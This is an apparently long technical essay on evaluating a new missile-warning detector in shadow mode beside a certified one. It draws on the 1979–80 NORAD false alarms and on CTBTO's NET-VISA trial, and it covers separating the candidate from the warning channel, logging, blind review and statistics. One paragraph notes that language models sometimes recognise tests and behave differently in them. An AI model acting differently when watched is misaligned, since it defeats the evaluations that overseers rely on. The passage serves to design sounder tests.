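Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner of the Technical University of Darmstadt proposed a partial remedy, which they called virtual assessment of automation in field operation. The automated driver runs silently in an ordinary car while a simulation calculates the path the car would have taken under its control. The test therefore includes some of the effects of the automated driver's own actions. However, the longer the simulated path continues, the more the simulation relies on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. For example, a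 cyclist who passed behind the car might have stopped if the car had braked earlier.

The pilots in the simulator had followed the advice, so Tuttell needed to know what would have happened without it. For 40 resolution advisories, he calculated the path the plane would have flown if the crew had continued with their clearance. The actual manoeuvres increased the vertical distance at the closest point in 37 of the 40 cases, and the average gain was 578 feet. These figures assume that, without the advisory, the pilots would not have seen and avoided the other plane. If some of them would have, the system's true benefit was smaller.

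### Project Bluebird: controllers for simulated aircraft

The open-loop problem is larger in air traffic control, because each instruction can affect many later ones. Project Bluebird, run by the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing AI agents that direct aircraft. The agents work in a *digital twin*, a simulation built from and updated with data about a real system. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which covers the upper airspace managed from the London Area Control Centre, between 19,500 and 66,000 feet. It can replay recorded flights or predict how an aircraft would respond to a new instruction. The project assesses its agents with a framework modelled on a basic course for trainee controllers.

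As of January 2026, the project also aimed to carry out the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace, but the team was still developing the twin's ability to receive live data. The planned feed is one-way, so live data can enter the twin but nothing can return to the real system through it.

When the agent and the human controller disagree in such a trial, engineers face an awkward choice. Suppose the agent turns a simulated aircraft left while the real one flies straight. If the twin follows the agent's instruction, the simulated traffic drifts away from the real traffic, and after a few minutes the agent and the human are solving different problems. If engineers keep resetting the twin to match the real aircraft, the agent never has to deal with the results of its instruction.

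Letting the simulation continue is more informative, but the result then depends on how well the twin models aircraft behaviour. The model gives a range of possible paths for each aircraft, since two planes of the same type may climb at different rates. Keane and colleagues therefore set out the evidence needed to show that the twin is accurate enough, but they do not claim to have finished gathering it. In missile warning, using simulated attacks will also require testing the simulator as well as the detector.

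### Why a detector suffers less

A missile launch happens whether or not the candidate reports it, and the satellite sends the same images to both detectors. The candidate therefore normally logs what it would have reported as the operational system. This makes a shadow run much stronger evidence about a launch detector than about a driving program or an air traffic controller. There are two important exceptions.

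Shadow mode can give misleading results for a detector whose output helps to steer a sensor. SBIRS satellites, for example, have a sensor that can be pointed at areas of interest. Suppose operators point it at a launch because the certified system reported one. The candidate then receives better images, even if it would never have detected the launch by itself, and its tracking record looks better than it would have without that help. The opposite happens when only the candidate detects a dim launch. Nobody points the sensor, so the candidate has to track the launch with poorer images than it would have had if operators acted on its reports.

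The log should record every change in where a sensor is pointed and the report that prompted it. Analysts can then score first detections separately from later tracking. They can trust the first detections more than the later tracking, as long as no earlier report had changed the sensor's view.

The second exception is a detector whose output changes what operators do. A crew that receives too many false alarms may raise the alert threshold or stop taking alerts seriously, and neither reaction can happen while the output is hidden. For example, before TCAS II was in wide use, analysts estimated from air traffic control radar data that 90 percent of advisories would require a vertical movement of less than 300 feet. In practice, pilots often moved much further, which disrupted controllers' work. Flight Safety Foundation's *Interim Reports Give TCAS Mixed Reviews* (1992) lists "excessive altitude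 displacements" among the problems. Later versions of the software aimed to reduce both the number of advisories and the size of pilots' responses.

The claim that the candidate would have given the same answers if its output had been acted on also depends on the kind of software it is. A *classifier* sorts inputs into categories, such as "launch" and "no launch", and a fixed classifier no longer changes after training. Given the same data and settings, it computes the same score whether the result goes to a log or to a warning crew. Engineers can check this by running identical recordings through the shadow and operational set-ups and comparing the scores.

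A general-purpose language model may not be so consistent. It responds to everything in its input, which might include the word "trial" in a file name or an empty recipient list. Developers have found that such models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them. This matters for warning tools that would combine intelligence reports with sensor data, since a language model would be a natural choice for reading the reports. If the candidate includes one, engineers should make its shadow-mode inputs match its operational ones, down to the file names and message headings. Even then, the model might respond to a clue the engineers missed, so a good record in shadow mode is weaker evidence for a language model than for a fixed classifier.

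## Connecting the candidate without letting it reach the warning channel

The candidate needs live data from the warning system, but its output must stay out of the *warning channel*, the computers, lines and displays that carry official reports to commanders. Engineers have to build and verify this separation. In 1979, test data leaked into the warning channel at NORAD, and commanders saw what looked like a full Soviet attack.

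### The false attack of 9 November 1979

NORAD was installing a set of computers called 427M in its command centre under Cheyenne Mountain. The Air Force had accepted the system in September 1979, according to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), and it was handling live warnings. But it had not reached *initial operational capability*, when the military considers a new system ready for its basic job. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) put that milestone in November 1981, five years late. Developers were still testing software on the live machines. NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer, but officials refused for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

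On 9 November, a simulated mass attack appeared on NORAD's live display, and the system automatically passed it on to other command centres. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency call. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

Some satellite and radar data also reached the other centres directly, so officers there could check NORAD's display against the sensors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the result in a report to President Carter, attached to Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed over 200 missiles coming from submarines, but within about a minute officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that they judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical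 Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting until NORAD's formal assessment.

Accounts of the cause differ. Many, including Hays's, attribute it to a training tape. UPI (2019) reported that a lieutenant colonel had loaded a war-games tape on the wrong machine, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* attributed it to a disk. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion, because the false attack came from software under test and reached the live display for unknown reasons. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

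Smith's undated Air Force article, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, adds that commanders notified the president and that Soviet forces responded. The declassified documents don't support either claim. The call went to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who learned that the alarm was false just before he would have phoned Carter. The Soviet response on record is a complaint from Leonid Brezhnev five days later.

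Brown assured Carter that this could not happen again, because a new rule forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, the computer of a new radar that was not yet operational treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test. The second error caused little trouble, because the testers had given every user 72 hours' notice, turned on warning lights and kept a voice line open.

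NORAD also got its separate test facility, which began work in September 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe it as electrically and physically separate from Cheyenne Mountain. GAO put the facility's cost at $16 million, though Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, gave "over $16 million" as the combined cost of the facility, better test procedures and a later hardware repair.

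### Building the connection

A shadow run cannot be completely separate from the certified system, because the candidate needs live data. Engineers first have to copy the sensor feed without disturbing it. If the certified system's computer had to wait for the candidate to acknowledge each message, a crash in the candidate could delay an official warning. An optical splitter avoids this by dividing the light in a fibre-optic cable between the two systems, without software.

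The team should copy the data as close to the sensors as it can. In November 1979, a shadow detector with its own feed from the satellites and radars would have reported nothing, while one that took its data from the affected computers might have reported the same false attack.

The copied data should then pass through a one-way link. A *data diode* is a cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. A firewall can also block return traffic, but someone can misconfigure it. The drawback of a diode is that the candidate has no way to trigger a resend when a message is lost, so the sender should number the messages to make gaps visible in the log. Otherwise, analysts might blame the candidate for missing a launch when it never received the data.

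The candidate also needs its own processors, memory, storage and power supply. On a shared machine, it could slow the baseline during a burst of launches, when delay matters most. Engineers can check for this by overloading the candidate and measuring whether the baseline's reports arrive later.

Both detectors should take the time from the same clock, because analysts will match their reports by time. Records from 1980 show how easily times get confused. GAO dates one set of Soviet launches to 15 March, but Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded the resulting call at 9:32 p.m. on 14 March. Both dates are correct if GAO used Greenwich time. Hart and Goldwater say a false alert on 6 June began at 3:38 p.m. NORAD's chronology, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), gives the time as 1949, which would be 3:49 p.m. in Washington if it is Greenwich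 time. An 11-minute discrepancy would be a problem for an analyst comparing two detectors, who may need to match reports a few seconds apart. The log should record when the sensor made each observation, when the data arrived and when each detector reported.

*Preprocessing* is the work done on raw data before detection, such as correcting for a sensor's calibration or removing known bright spots. If the two detectors receive differently processed data, analysts may mistake a difference in preprocessing for a difference in detection performance. Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those of the other command centres could assess identical input differently. The Air Force had known of the problem since 1980 but had yet to resolve about half of the differences. A shadow team can look for such differences before the run by sending the same recording through both systems and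 comparing the data at each stage. If the candidate's design includes new preprocessing, the team should keep it but log the intermediate results so that analysts can trace a disagreement to its source.

Once everything matches, engineers should freeze the candidate and log cryptographic hashes of the trained model, code, settings and calibration tables with every output. A *cryptographic hash* is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. A version number is not enough, because someone can change a settings file without changing the number. Engineers should also keep a record of the hardware. When the Air Force checked more than 400 circuits in the 427M system after the 1980 failures, it found errors in both the wiring and the documents describing it.

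Every output from the candidate should be labeled non-operational, in case someone copies it into a briefing or another system. But a label inside an ordinary warning message works only if the receiving software reads it correctly, so it is safer to write the output in a format that the warning displays cannot read.

Finally, the team should try to break the separation. Engineers can feed the candidate a simulated attack, restart it and unplug it, then confirm that nothing changes on the baseline's side. They should insert the simulated attack on the candidate's side of the one-way link so that it cannot reach the baseline by mistake. Crews should have advance notice and an open voice line, as they did on 6 March 1980. The team should repeat the test after any repair, because a temporary cable can create a new path to the baseline.

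The Air Force set up a permanent unit for this kind of work in 1980. Smith writes that the unit prepares about 150 test and exercise configurations a year and that no incident has occurred in any test it oversaw. That is a good record, though the account of it comes from the Air Force itself.

### June 1980: a fault in the outgoing link

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200, and the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's command centre began to show false missiles about 12 minutes after the first ones appeared, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), while NORAD's own screens showed none.

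Officers soon doubted the numbers because the sensors had detected no launches, the counts followed no sensible pattern, and different centres had different figures. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

The false numbers came from messages that NORAD constantly sent the other centres to test the lines. These messages had the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty component in the communications equipment replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's display received its data by another route, so the staff could not see what their own system was sending.

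Engineers installed software to catch a repeat of the error. On 6 June they ran the system in the same configuration as before, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault recurred, the new software failed to stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again.

A defence official later told a House hearing that the sensors and the main computer had worked without error. The faulty chip was on a circuit board that connected the communications equipment to the outgoing line, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981). NORAD changed the line-test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report. It also added software to check that each outgoing message matched the original, and a display of what it was sending.

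A shadow detector could have had a perfect log for both days, because the fault occurred downstream of detection. The separation is meant to keep the candidate off the outgoing link it would use after promotion, so a shadow run does not test that link. On the day of promotion, engineers would connect the link, switch to the operational message format and remove the non-operational mark. The candidate's first official warning would then depend on equipment and settings that had not been tested in the shadow run.

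The outgoing link therefore needs its own test. Engineers can send the candidate's messages, in their operational format, over a duplicate line to a duplicate display and compare what arrives, digit by digit, with what the candidate sent. They should test the link both under heavy load and over long periods with nothing to report, because the June fault appeared in messages that should have shown no missiles. They should then run a short test on the real line, with the same notice and voice line as any other test on live equipment.

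### What a shadow log could have caught

GAO lists five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, but the last is doubtful. Hart and Goldwater list only four, and the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, written on 6 June 1980, places that day's alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference.

| Date | Event | Cause | Could a shadow log have revealed the problem? |
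|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar reported a falling rocket body as a missile | Sensor data | Yes, if the candidate identified the object correctly |
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack reached live displays | Test data | Yes, if the candidate had its own feed from the sensors |
| 15 March 1980 | One of several Soviet training launches seemed to threaten North America | Real launches | Partly, if the log included predicted impact areas |
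| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip altered outgoing messages | Hardware | No |
| 6 June 1980 (disputed) | The same fault recurred during a test | Hardware | No |

The October case suits shadow mode best. A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, writes that the system reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. No second radar confirmed it. A candidate that recognised the rocket body would have disagreed with the baseline, and analysts could have resolved the disagreement by checking a catalogue of objects in orbit.

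In November, one system would have shown hundreds of missiles and the other none. Analysts who saw the candidate's output only several hours later could not have helped the crew. The investigators never established how the false data got across, but the log could have helped them narrow down where in the system it had entered.

The March launches were real, so two good detectors would both have reported them. The alarm came from the *threat fan*, the range of places where a missile might land. One missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, though the missiles came down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. To compare the detectors on such a case, the team needs each one's predicted impact area and the time at which it ruled out North America, because a log of only "launch" or "no launch" would not show how they differed.

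For the June alerts, the team would have needed to record what the other command centres received, as well as what each detector reported.

### How separate the copy should be

It is safest to run the candidate on its own machines in another building, but a more separate copy resembles the operational system less. NORAD reproduced the June fault by running its real equipment. A new duplicate would presumably have had a working chip, so the same test would have found nothing. But the test on the real equipment set off a second false alert within days of the first, and it did not fully settle the cause. Brown reported in July that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again.

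A shadow run should keep the detectors separate but make their operating conditions as similar as possible. The candidate should run on the model of computer it would use after promotion, with the same operating software and the full live data feed. Most faults in the detection software should appear in this setup, but a worn component or wiring error in the operational equipment will not, so engineers still need to run short tests on that equipment.

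During those tests, another system should carry the official warnings. In 1980, NORAD had a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. It became the primary warning computer after the June alerts, and 427M returned to normal operation only on 6 November, after a team of outside experts agreed that the repairs were adequate. A backup that shared the outgoing link with the system under test would give less protection, because one fault in the link could corrupt the messages from both.

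## Recording and judging disagreements

Recording or checking disagreements carelessly can make the candidate look much better or worse than it is. The closest real case is nuclear-test monitoring, where a machine-learning program has run beside the standard software for years.

### NET-VISA beside the standard software

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a data centre in Vienna that receives signals from seismic and sound sensors around the world. Software works out which signals from different stations came from the same earthquake or explosion. Analysts then correct the software's list of events by hand, deleting false ones and adding those it missed.

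The standard program is Global Association. Its intended successor, NET-VISA, looks for the set of events that best explains all the signals, using probabilities learned from events that analysts have confirmed. Arora, Russell and Sudderth reported that NET-VISA missed around 60 percent fewer events than the standard program.

NET-VISA began running on live data in July 2017. At first, analysts examined its results but did not use them in the official bulletin (Le Bras, Arora and colleagues, *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, 2019). This stage was close to a shadow run. From January 2018 the analysts used the results systematically, but as a supplement. They first reviewed the standard program's list and then looked at additional events from NET-VISA (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*).

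Both programs start from the same station detections. If the software that produces those detections misses a signal at a station, neither program can use it, so both can miss the same event. Two launch detectors can also miss the same launch.

### What to log

To fill in all four combinations of answers, the team needs a list of events that either detector could have reported. When neither detector reports anything, the sensor data has no obvious division into events. One solution is to put a simple filter ahead of both detectors to record every brightening above a low limit. Each of these *screened events* gets a row in the log, whether or not a detector reports it. The filter will miss launches that are too faint, so the team still has to compare the log with an independent list of launches.

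Each row should give both detectors' scores and thresholds as well as their answers. If only the candidate reported an event, it matters whether the baseline's score was just below its threshold or close to zero. Engineers can use the scores to work out how a different threshold would have changed the answers, though they would need a new run to confirm it.

The row also needs the times and version hashes described earlier, and a note of whether each detector was running and receiving data. A launch that occurs while a detector is restarting still counts as a miss, because the crew would have had no warning from that detector. But the fix differs from the one for a detector that processed the plume's signal and rejected it, so the team should be able to count the two kinds of miss separately.

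Engineers should save the raw images from shortly before to shortly after every screened event, including events on which the detectors agree, so that reviewers can check those cases later. With 20,000 screened events in 180 days, the team would save about 111 clips a day.

### Matching two reports to one event

The detectors will rarely report a launch at the same moment or place it at exactly the same point, so the team needs a rule for how close two reports must be to count as one event. If the limits are too tight, a launch that both detectors reported is recorded as two disagreements, and each detector appears to have missed a launch that the other caught. If they are too loose, two missiles fired seconds apart from neighbouring sites may count as one, which can hide a miss.

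The limits used to match events can change a comparison a great deal. Pejic and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *International Monitoring System's Detection and Screening Capability in Australia*, compared the lists from NET-VISA and the standard program with Australia's national earthquake records for May to December 2018. When they counted any two events within 200 kilometres and 60 seconds of each other as a match, NET-VISA had 28 matches and the standard program 21. When they cut the time limit to 10 seconds, NET-VISA had 21 and the standard program 10. NET-VISA went from having a third more matches than the standard program to having more than twice as many, although neither program's output had changed.

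A missile-warning team should set the matching limits before the run, based on the sensors' known timing and location errors. It can then repeat the count with tighter and looser limits. If the candidate is ahead under one set of limits and behind under another, the result depends on the matching rule.

It is safer to match reports by the evidence behind them, such as the same bright pixels in the same images. Bondár, Le Bras and colleagues (2017) used a similar method in *Evaluation of NET-VISA association and location performance using Ground Truth events*. They first paired events within two minutes and five degrees of latitude and longitude, which can be more than 500 kilometres, then checked by hand whether the paired events shared signals at the same stations.

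They also found five NET-VISA events that matched only two real ones, so the program had split at least one event into several. The log should count such duplicates separately. A missile-warning detector that reported one launch as three would detect the launch but make the attack look larger than it was.

Matching is harder when the detectors have different rules for what to report. The CTBTO's official criteria require an event to have a minimum amount of evidence from its stations. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments*, report that NET-VISA formed some events that did not meet these criteria, and that applying them lowered its performance by 5 percent. Arora, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Uniform Prior and Event Definition Criteria*, found that with the criteria built in, NET-VISA listed fewer events than the standard program.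 Its list still overlapped more with the analysts' bulletins than the standard program's did, so the looser rules explained only part of its lead.

The retrained detector might report a launch after one bright image, while the certified system waits for three. The team should compare them with each using its own reporting rule, because those rules determine which warnings crews would receive. A second comparison, with both using the same rule, would show whether the retrained detector is better at recognising launches or just quicker to report them.

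### Judging cases blind

Analysts should judge each case *blind*, without knowing which detector reported it or what scores it received. Each case file should contain the sensor clip and any later evidence, such as radar tracks and launch announcements. Two analysts can study the file separately and write down their verdicts before anyone reveals the detectors' answers. If their verdicts differ, a third analyst can decide. The clips should all start at the same point relative to the screened event, because a clip that started at the moment of an alert would reveal the alert.

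Some cases will remain unsettled. A radar track can confirm a launch, but the lack of one rarely proves that nothing was launched, since the missile may have flown outside radar coverage. Many of the unsettled cases will probably be ones that only the candidate reported, because a plume that the baseline missed is likely to be faint. Counting them all as false alarms may penalise the candidate for detecting real launches that the baseline missed, while counting them all as launches would give it credit for reporting noise. The best course is to record these cases as "undecided" and calculate the results both ways.

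The CTBTO's experience shows how judging that isn't blind can favour the existing program. Analysts built their bulletin by correcting the standard program's list of events, which biased the bulletin towards that program, according to Bondár, Arora and Le Bras in *NET-VISA*. They argue that many of the NET-VISA program's extra events, which were missing from the bulletin, could be real. Anyone who used the bulletin as an answer key would have counted those events as mistakes. But they also report that many of the extra events based only on infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear, appeared to be fake.

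Bondár, Arora and Le Bras used an American earthquake catalogue for a fairer comparison, but the catalogue leaves out more of the small events and draws partly on the same stations. A missile-warning team could have a similar problem with an official record of past launches if its compilers relied on the baseline's reports.

The case files should also include events on which the detectors agreed. Analysts who receive only disagreements know that in every file one of the detectors must be wrong, and they never see the errors that both detectors make.

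### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. The candidate and the baseline run side by side for 180 days, and the filter records 20,000 screened infrared events. Analysts judge every event that at least one detector reported, and they settle all of them.

| | Events | Real launches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report | 290 | 283 | 7 |
| Candidate only | 40 | 12 | 28 |
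| Baseline only | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Neither | 19,655 | Unknown | 0 |

The candidate detected 283 + 12 = 295 launches, 2 percent more than the baseline's 283 + 5 = 288. The ratio of these counts, 295/288 = 1.02, is the candidate's *relative sensitivity*. The candidate raised 7 + 28 = 35 false alarms, about twice the baseline's 7 + 10 = 17, so the ratio of false alarms is 35/17 = 2.06.

If the analysts had checked only the 55 disagreements, they would have saved most of the work. But with 12 launches detected only by the candidate and 5 only by the baseline, they might have concluded that the candidate detects more than twice as many launches. The team could correct most of this error by assuming that all 290 shared reports were real. The ratio of false alarms would still be wrong, at 28/10 = 2.8, because both totals would omit the seven shared false alarms.

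Another shortcut is to treat the baseline's reports as correct and check only the cases where the candidate differs. At first the candidate appears to have missed 15 launches and raised 40 false alarms. Checking reduces those numbers to 5 and 28. These corrections can only improve the candidate's score, because nobody looks for cases where both detectors were wrong. Medical researchers call this *discrepant analysis*, and it can make a new test look better than it is.

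In the example, the detectors agree on fewer than two reports a day, so the analysts can check them all. If there were too many, the team could check a random sample. A sample of 100 from the 290 shared reports would contain two or three of the seven false alarms on average, and would have only a 5 percent chance of containing none.

### Why the ratios do not depend on launches that both missed

Analysts have not checked the 19,655 events that neither detector reported, and some of those may be launches. The two ratios are still correct. To see why, let *a* be the number of launches that both detectors reported, *b* the number that only the candidate reported, *c* the number that only the baseline reported and *d* the unknown number of common misses. The total number of launches is *a + b + c + d*, so the two sensitivities are:

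- candidate: (*a + b*) / (*a + b + c + d*)
- baseline: (*a + c*) / (*a + b + c + d*)

Dividing the first fraction by the second cancels the total and leaves (*a + b*) / (*a + c*). This doesn't include the unknown *d*, so there is no need to check the fourth cell. The same cancellation works for false alarms, because both detectors ran on the same set of non-launches.

The epidemiologist Arthur Schatzkin and colleagues described this approach in 1987 for comparing medical screening tests. Doctors can't give every healthy-looking person a biopsy, but they can investigate everyone who tests positive on either of two tests. From those results they can tell which test detects more disease, but not how much disease both tests miss.

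The candidate's own sensitivity does depend on *d*. The analysts know of 300 launches, so the result depends on how many more there were.

| Common misses | Total launches | Candidate's sensitivity | Baseline's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 98% | 96% |
| 50 | 350 | 84% | 82% |
| 300 | 600 | 49% | 48% |

The relative sensitivity is 1.02 in every row, so a report that gives only this figure could describe two excellent detectors or two that miss half of all launches.

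Launches that both systems missed have little effect on the candidate's false-alarm rate. The candidate raised 35 false alarms from 19,700 non-launches if there were no such misses, or from 19,400 if there were 300, and the rate is about 0.18 percent either way.

A random sample of the fourth cell can miss every launch in it. If 50 launches were hidden among the 19,655 events, a sample of 500 would have a 28 percent chance of containing none of them. Analysts can improve their chances by sampling more heavily from events with scores just below either threshold, then adjusting for the uneven sampling. But they may fail to recognise a faint launch in the sample, which would make their estimate of the misses shared by both detectors too low. The independent list of launches avoids this problem for the launches it includes.

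### The 292 known events

The CTBTO comparisons include a count of common misses. Researchers ran NET-VISA on stored data from 2013 and compared the results with 292 seismic events that the International Seismological Centre selected because their locations were known precisely. Bondár and colleagues reported in 2017 that NET-VISA found 91 percent of the events, the standard program 69 percent and the analysts 88 percent.

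Those percentages leave out the 150 events that were in none of the three lists. NET-VISA found 129 of the other 142, or 91 percent, but only 44 percent of all 292. The standard program found 98, or 34 percent of all 292. The relative sensitivity is 129/98 = 1.32 with either total, because the total cancels out.

In a 2019 version of the comparison, Le Bras and colleagues estimated that 144 events were in none of the lists. NET-VISA had found 135 events, and the standard program had found 99.

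Bondár and colleagues report that the missing events were small local or regional ones. The CTBTO's stations are spread thinly across the world, and the network is not meant to record every small tremor that a dense national network can. Most of the missing events were therefore probably too weak for it to record, in which case better software would not have helped. The comparison doesn't show this for each event, so a better program might have found some of them.

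For every launch that both detectors missed, a missile-warning team should estimate from the missile type, cloud cover and viewing angle whether the plume should have been visible to the sensor. It should not conclude that a plume was too faint just because both detectors missed it, since that would excuse every shared miss. The team can then report two sensitivities, one for all known launches and one for those the sensor should have been able to see. Crews need the first to know what they might miss, and developers need the second to know what they could improve.

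Some shared misses may come from training. Pejic and Spiliopoulos reported that neither program was capturing any events in the Pilbara, a mining region in Western Australia. They noted that NET-VISA learned from the analysts' bulletin, so if the bulletin had no events from a region, the program would learn to treat events there as unlikely. NET-VISA does allow a small probability of an event anywhere on Earth, to cover explosions in unexpected places, but this seemed to have little effect in the Pilbara. They also wondered whether the nearest stations were poorly suited to the high-frequency signals from that region. They suggested training NET-VISA on national earthquake records instead.

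### Could the differences be luck?

In the invented example, the candidate detected seven more launches than the baseline. *McNemar's test* measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. It uses only the 17 launches that one detector reported and the other missed, because the 283 that both reported don't favour either one.

If the detectors were equally sensitive, each of those 17 launches would be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of at least 12 heads would be about 7 percent. A split of 12 to 5 in the baseline's favour would have been just as surprising, so the exact version of the test doubles this figure. The result is a *p-value* of about 0.14, which is the chance that equally sensitive detectors would produce a split at least this uneven in either direction. The log therefore gives only weak evidence that the candidate is more sensitive. It doesn't show that the two are equally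 sensitive either, because 17 launches are too few to reveal a modest difference.

The false alarms give a clearer result. Of the 38 that only one detector raised, 28 came from the candidate and 10 from the baseline. The same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.005, so chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split.

A run twice as long with the same proportions would have 24 launches against 10, and the p-value would fall from 0.14 to about 0.02. But the team can't simply extend the run after seeing the first p-value, because they would then be choosing when to stop based on the results.

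The result also depends on the analysts' verdicts. If two of the candidate's 12 extra launches turned out to be false alarms, the split would be 10 to 5 and the p-value would rise to about 0.30. The team should therefore recalculate the results with the undecided cases counted first as real launches and then as false alarms.

McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. If 20 of the candidate's 28 extra false alarms came from sunlight on the same bank of cloud during one afternoon, they would be closer to one independent case than to 20. The team can group false alarms with the same cause and repeat the test on the groups. It should still report the original count, because a crew would have had to deal with all 20 alerts.

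The five launches that only the baseline reported need individual attention, whatever the p-value. A new detector can be better overall and still miss events that the old one would have caught. In *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, NET-VISA was generally superior to the standard program but missed some events that the standard program had detected. Under the pass marks suggested earlier, the candidate could not pass until the team had explained all five misses. If all five were launches of the same missile type, the candidate might have a serious weakness that the totals don't show.

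### Weighing misses against false alarms

A team that wants to combine missed launches and false alarms into one score has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed launch. NET-VISA's developers faced a similar choice, and *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, describes a measure that gives a missed event roughly ten times the weight of a false one.

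With that weight, the candidate in the invented example would have 5 × 10 + 35 = 85 penalty points and the baseline would have 12 × 10 + 17 = 137, so the candidate would win easily. If a missed launch counted only twice as much as a false alarm, the baseline would win narrowly, with 41 points to the candidate's 45. The two tie when a miss counts about 2.6 times as much as a false alarm, because the candidate detected seven more launches but raised 18 more false alarms. Launches that both systems missed would add the same number of points to both totals, so they would not change the winner.

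A weight that suits earthquake monitoring should not be used for missile warning. A false event at the CTBTO takes up some of an analyst's time, whereas a false missile warning could send bomber crews to their aircraft, as one did in 1980. The right weight also depends on the event, since missing a test rocket is much less serious than missing a missile aimed at a city. The team should therefore report launches and false alarms separately, even if it also calculates a combined score.

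### How NET-VISA moved towards replacing the standard program

After analysts began using NET-VISA's results in 2018, the number of events in their bulletin rose by 4.6 percent, or about seven a day. Ali and colleagues calculated this by comparing 1,200 days after the change with two earlier periods of the same length. The standard program listed slightly fewer events in the last period, which they attribute to fewer earthquakes, so a rise in earthquakes is unlikely to explain the gain.

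The 4.6 percent is the gain from adding NET-VISA to the standard program and the analysts' own searches, so it does not measure how NET-VISA would perform alone. Some of the extra events may have been too poorly recorded for the official bulletin, which includes only events that meet the CTBTO's criteria. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos report that the share of analysts' events that failed to qualify grew from 4 percent in 2002 to 26 percent in 2022, and they link the growth to the increasing number of stations.

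NET-VISA also retrained every week on recent bulletins, so the version analysts saw in December differed slightly from the one they saw in July. Once they began adding its discoveries to their bulletin, those discoveries became part of its training data. This could help NET-VISA learn about events that the standard program used to miss, but it could also reinforce any mistakes the analysts didn't catch. The weekly changes also make a comparison over several years harder to interpret.

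Experts worried that an error in the weekly training might disrupt the centre's work, so Shashkin and colleagues built a version that learned from about ten years of data. In an eight-week test, its overlap with the analysts' bulletin rose from 77 to 78 percent. The gain is small, but a version that stays the same for long periods is easier to evaluate.

Replacing the standard program also required testing the full processing chain. The centre uses each automatic list to help decide which extra station data to request for the next one, so a program that runs only at the last step depends partly on the standard program's earlier lists. Developers were still testing a full version in June 2023, according to *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023). Ali and colleagues recommended swapping the two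 programs so that analysts would start from NET-VISA's list.

In 2025 a CTBTO working group approved that change for the version with long-term training, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The approval came about eight years after NET-VISA first ran on live data, and the report does not give a date for the switch. After the switch, analysts will still review NET-VISA's events before they enter the official bulletin, which takes about two days, whereas a missile-warning crew would have only minutes to catch a new detector's mistakes.

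## What a run can prove about false alarms

Shadow running gives stronger evidence about false alarms than about anything else a detector does. The run can test whether the candidate detects launches only when someone launches something, but it tests for false alarms continuously, against real clouds, sunlight and sensor noise.

The team should count two kinds of false alarm separately. A *routine false launch report* is a single mistake, such as taking a glint of sunlight for a plume, and a crew can usually dismiss it. A *false indication of attack*, such as those of 1979 and 1980, is a report of many missiles, or of one heading for the country, when there is no attack. A half-year log will probably contain dozens of routine false reports and no false indications of attack.

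Both counts should cover only the time when the candidate was receiving data and able to report, because a crashed detector raises no false alarms.

### Routine false launch reports

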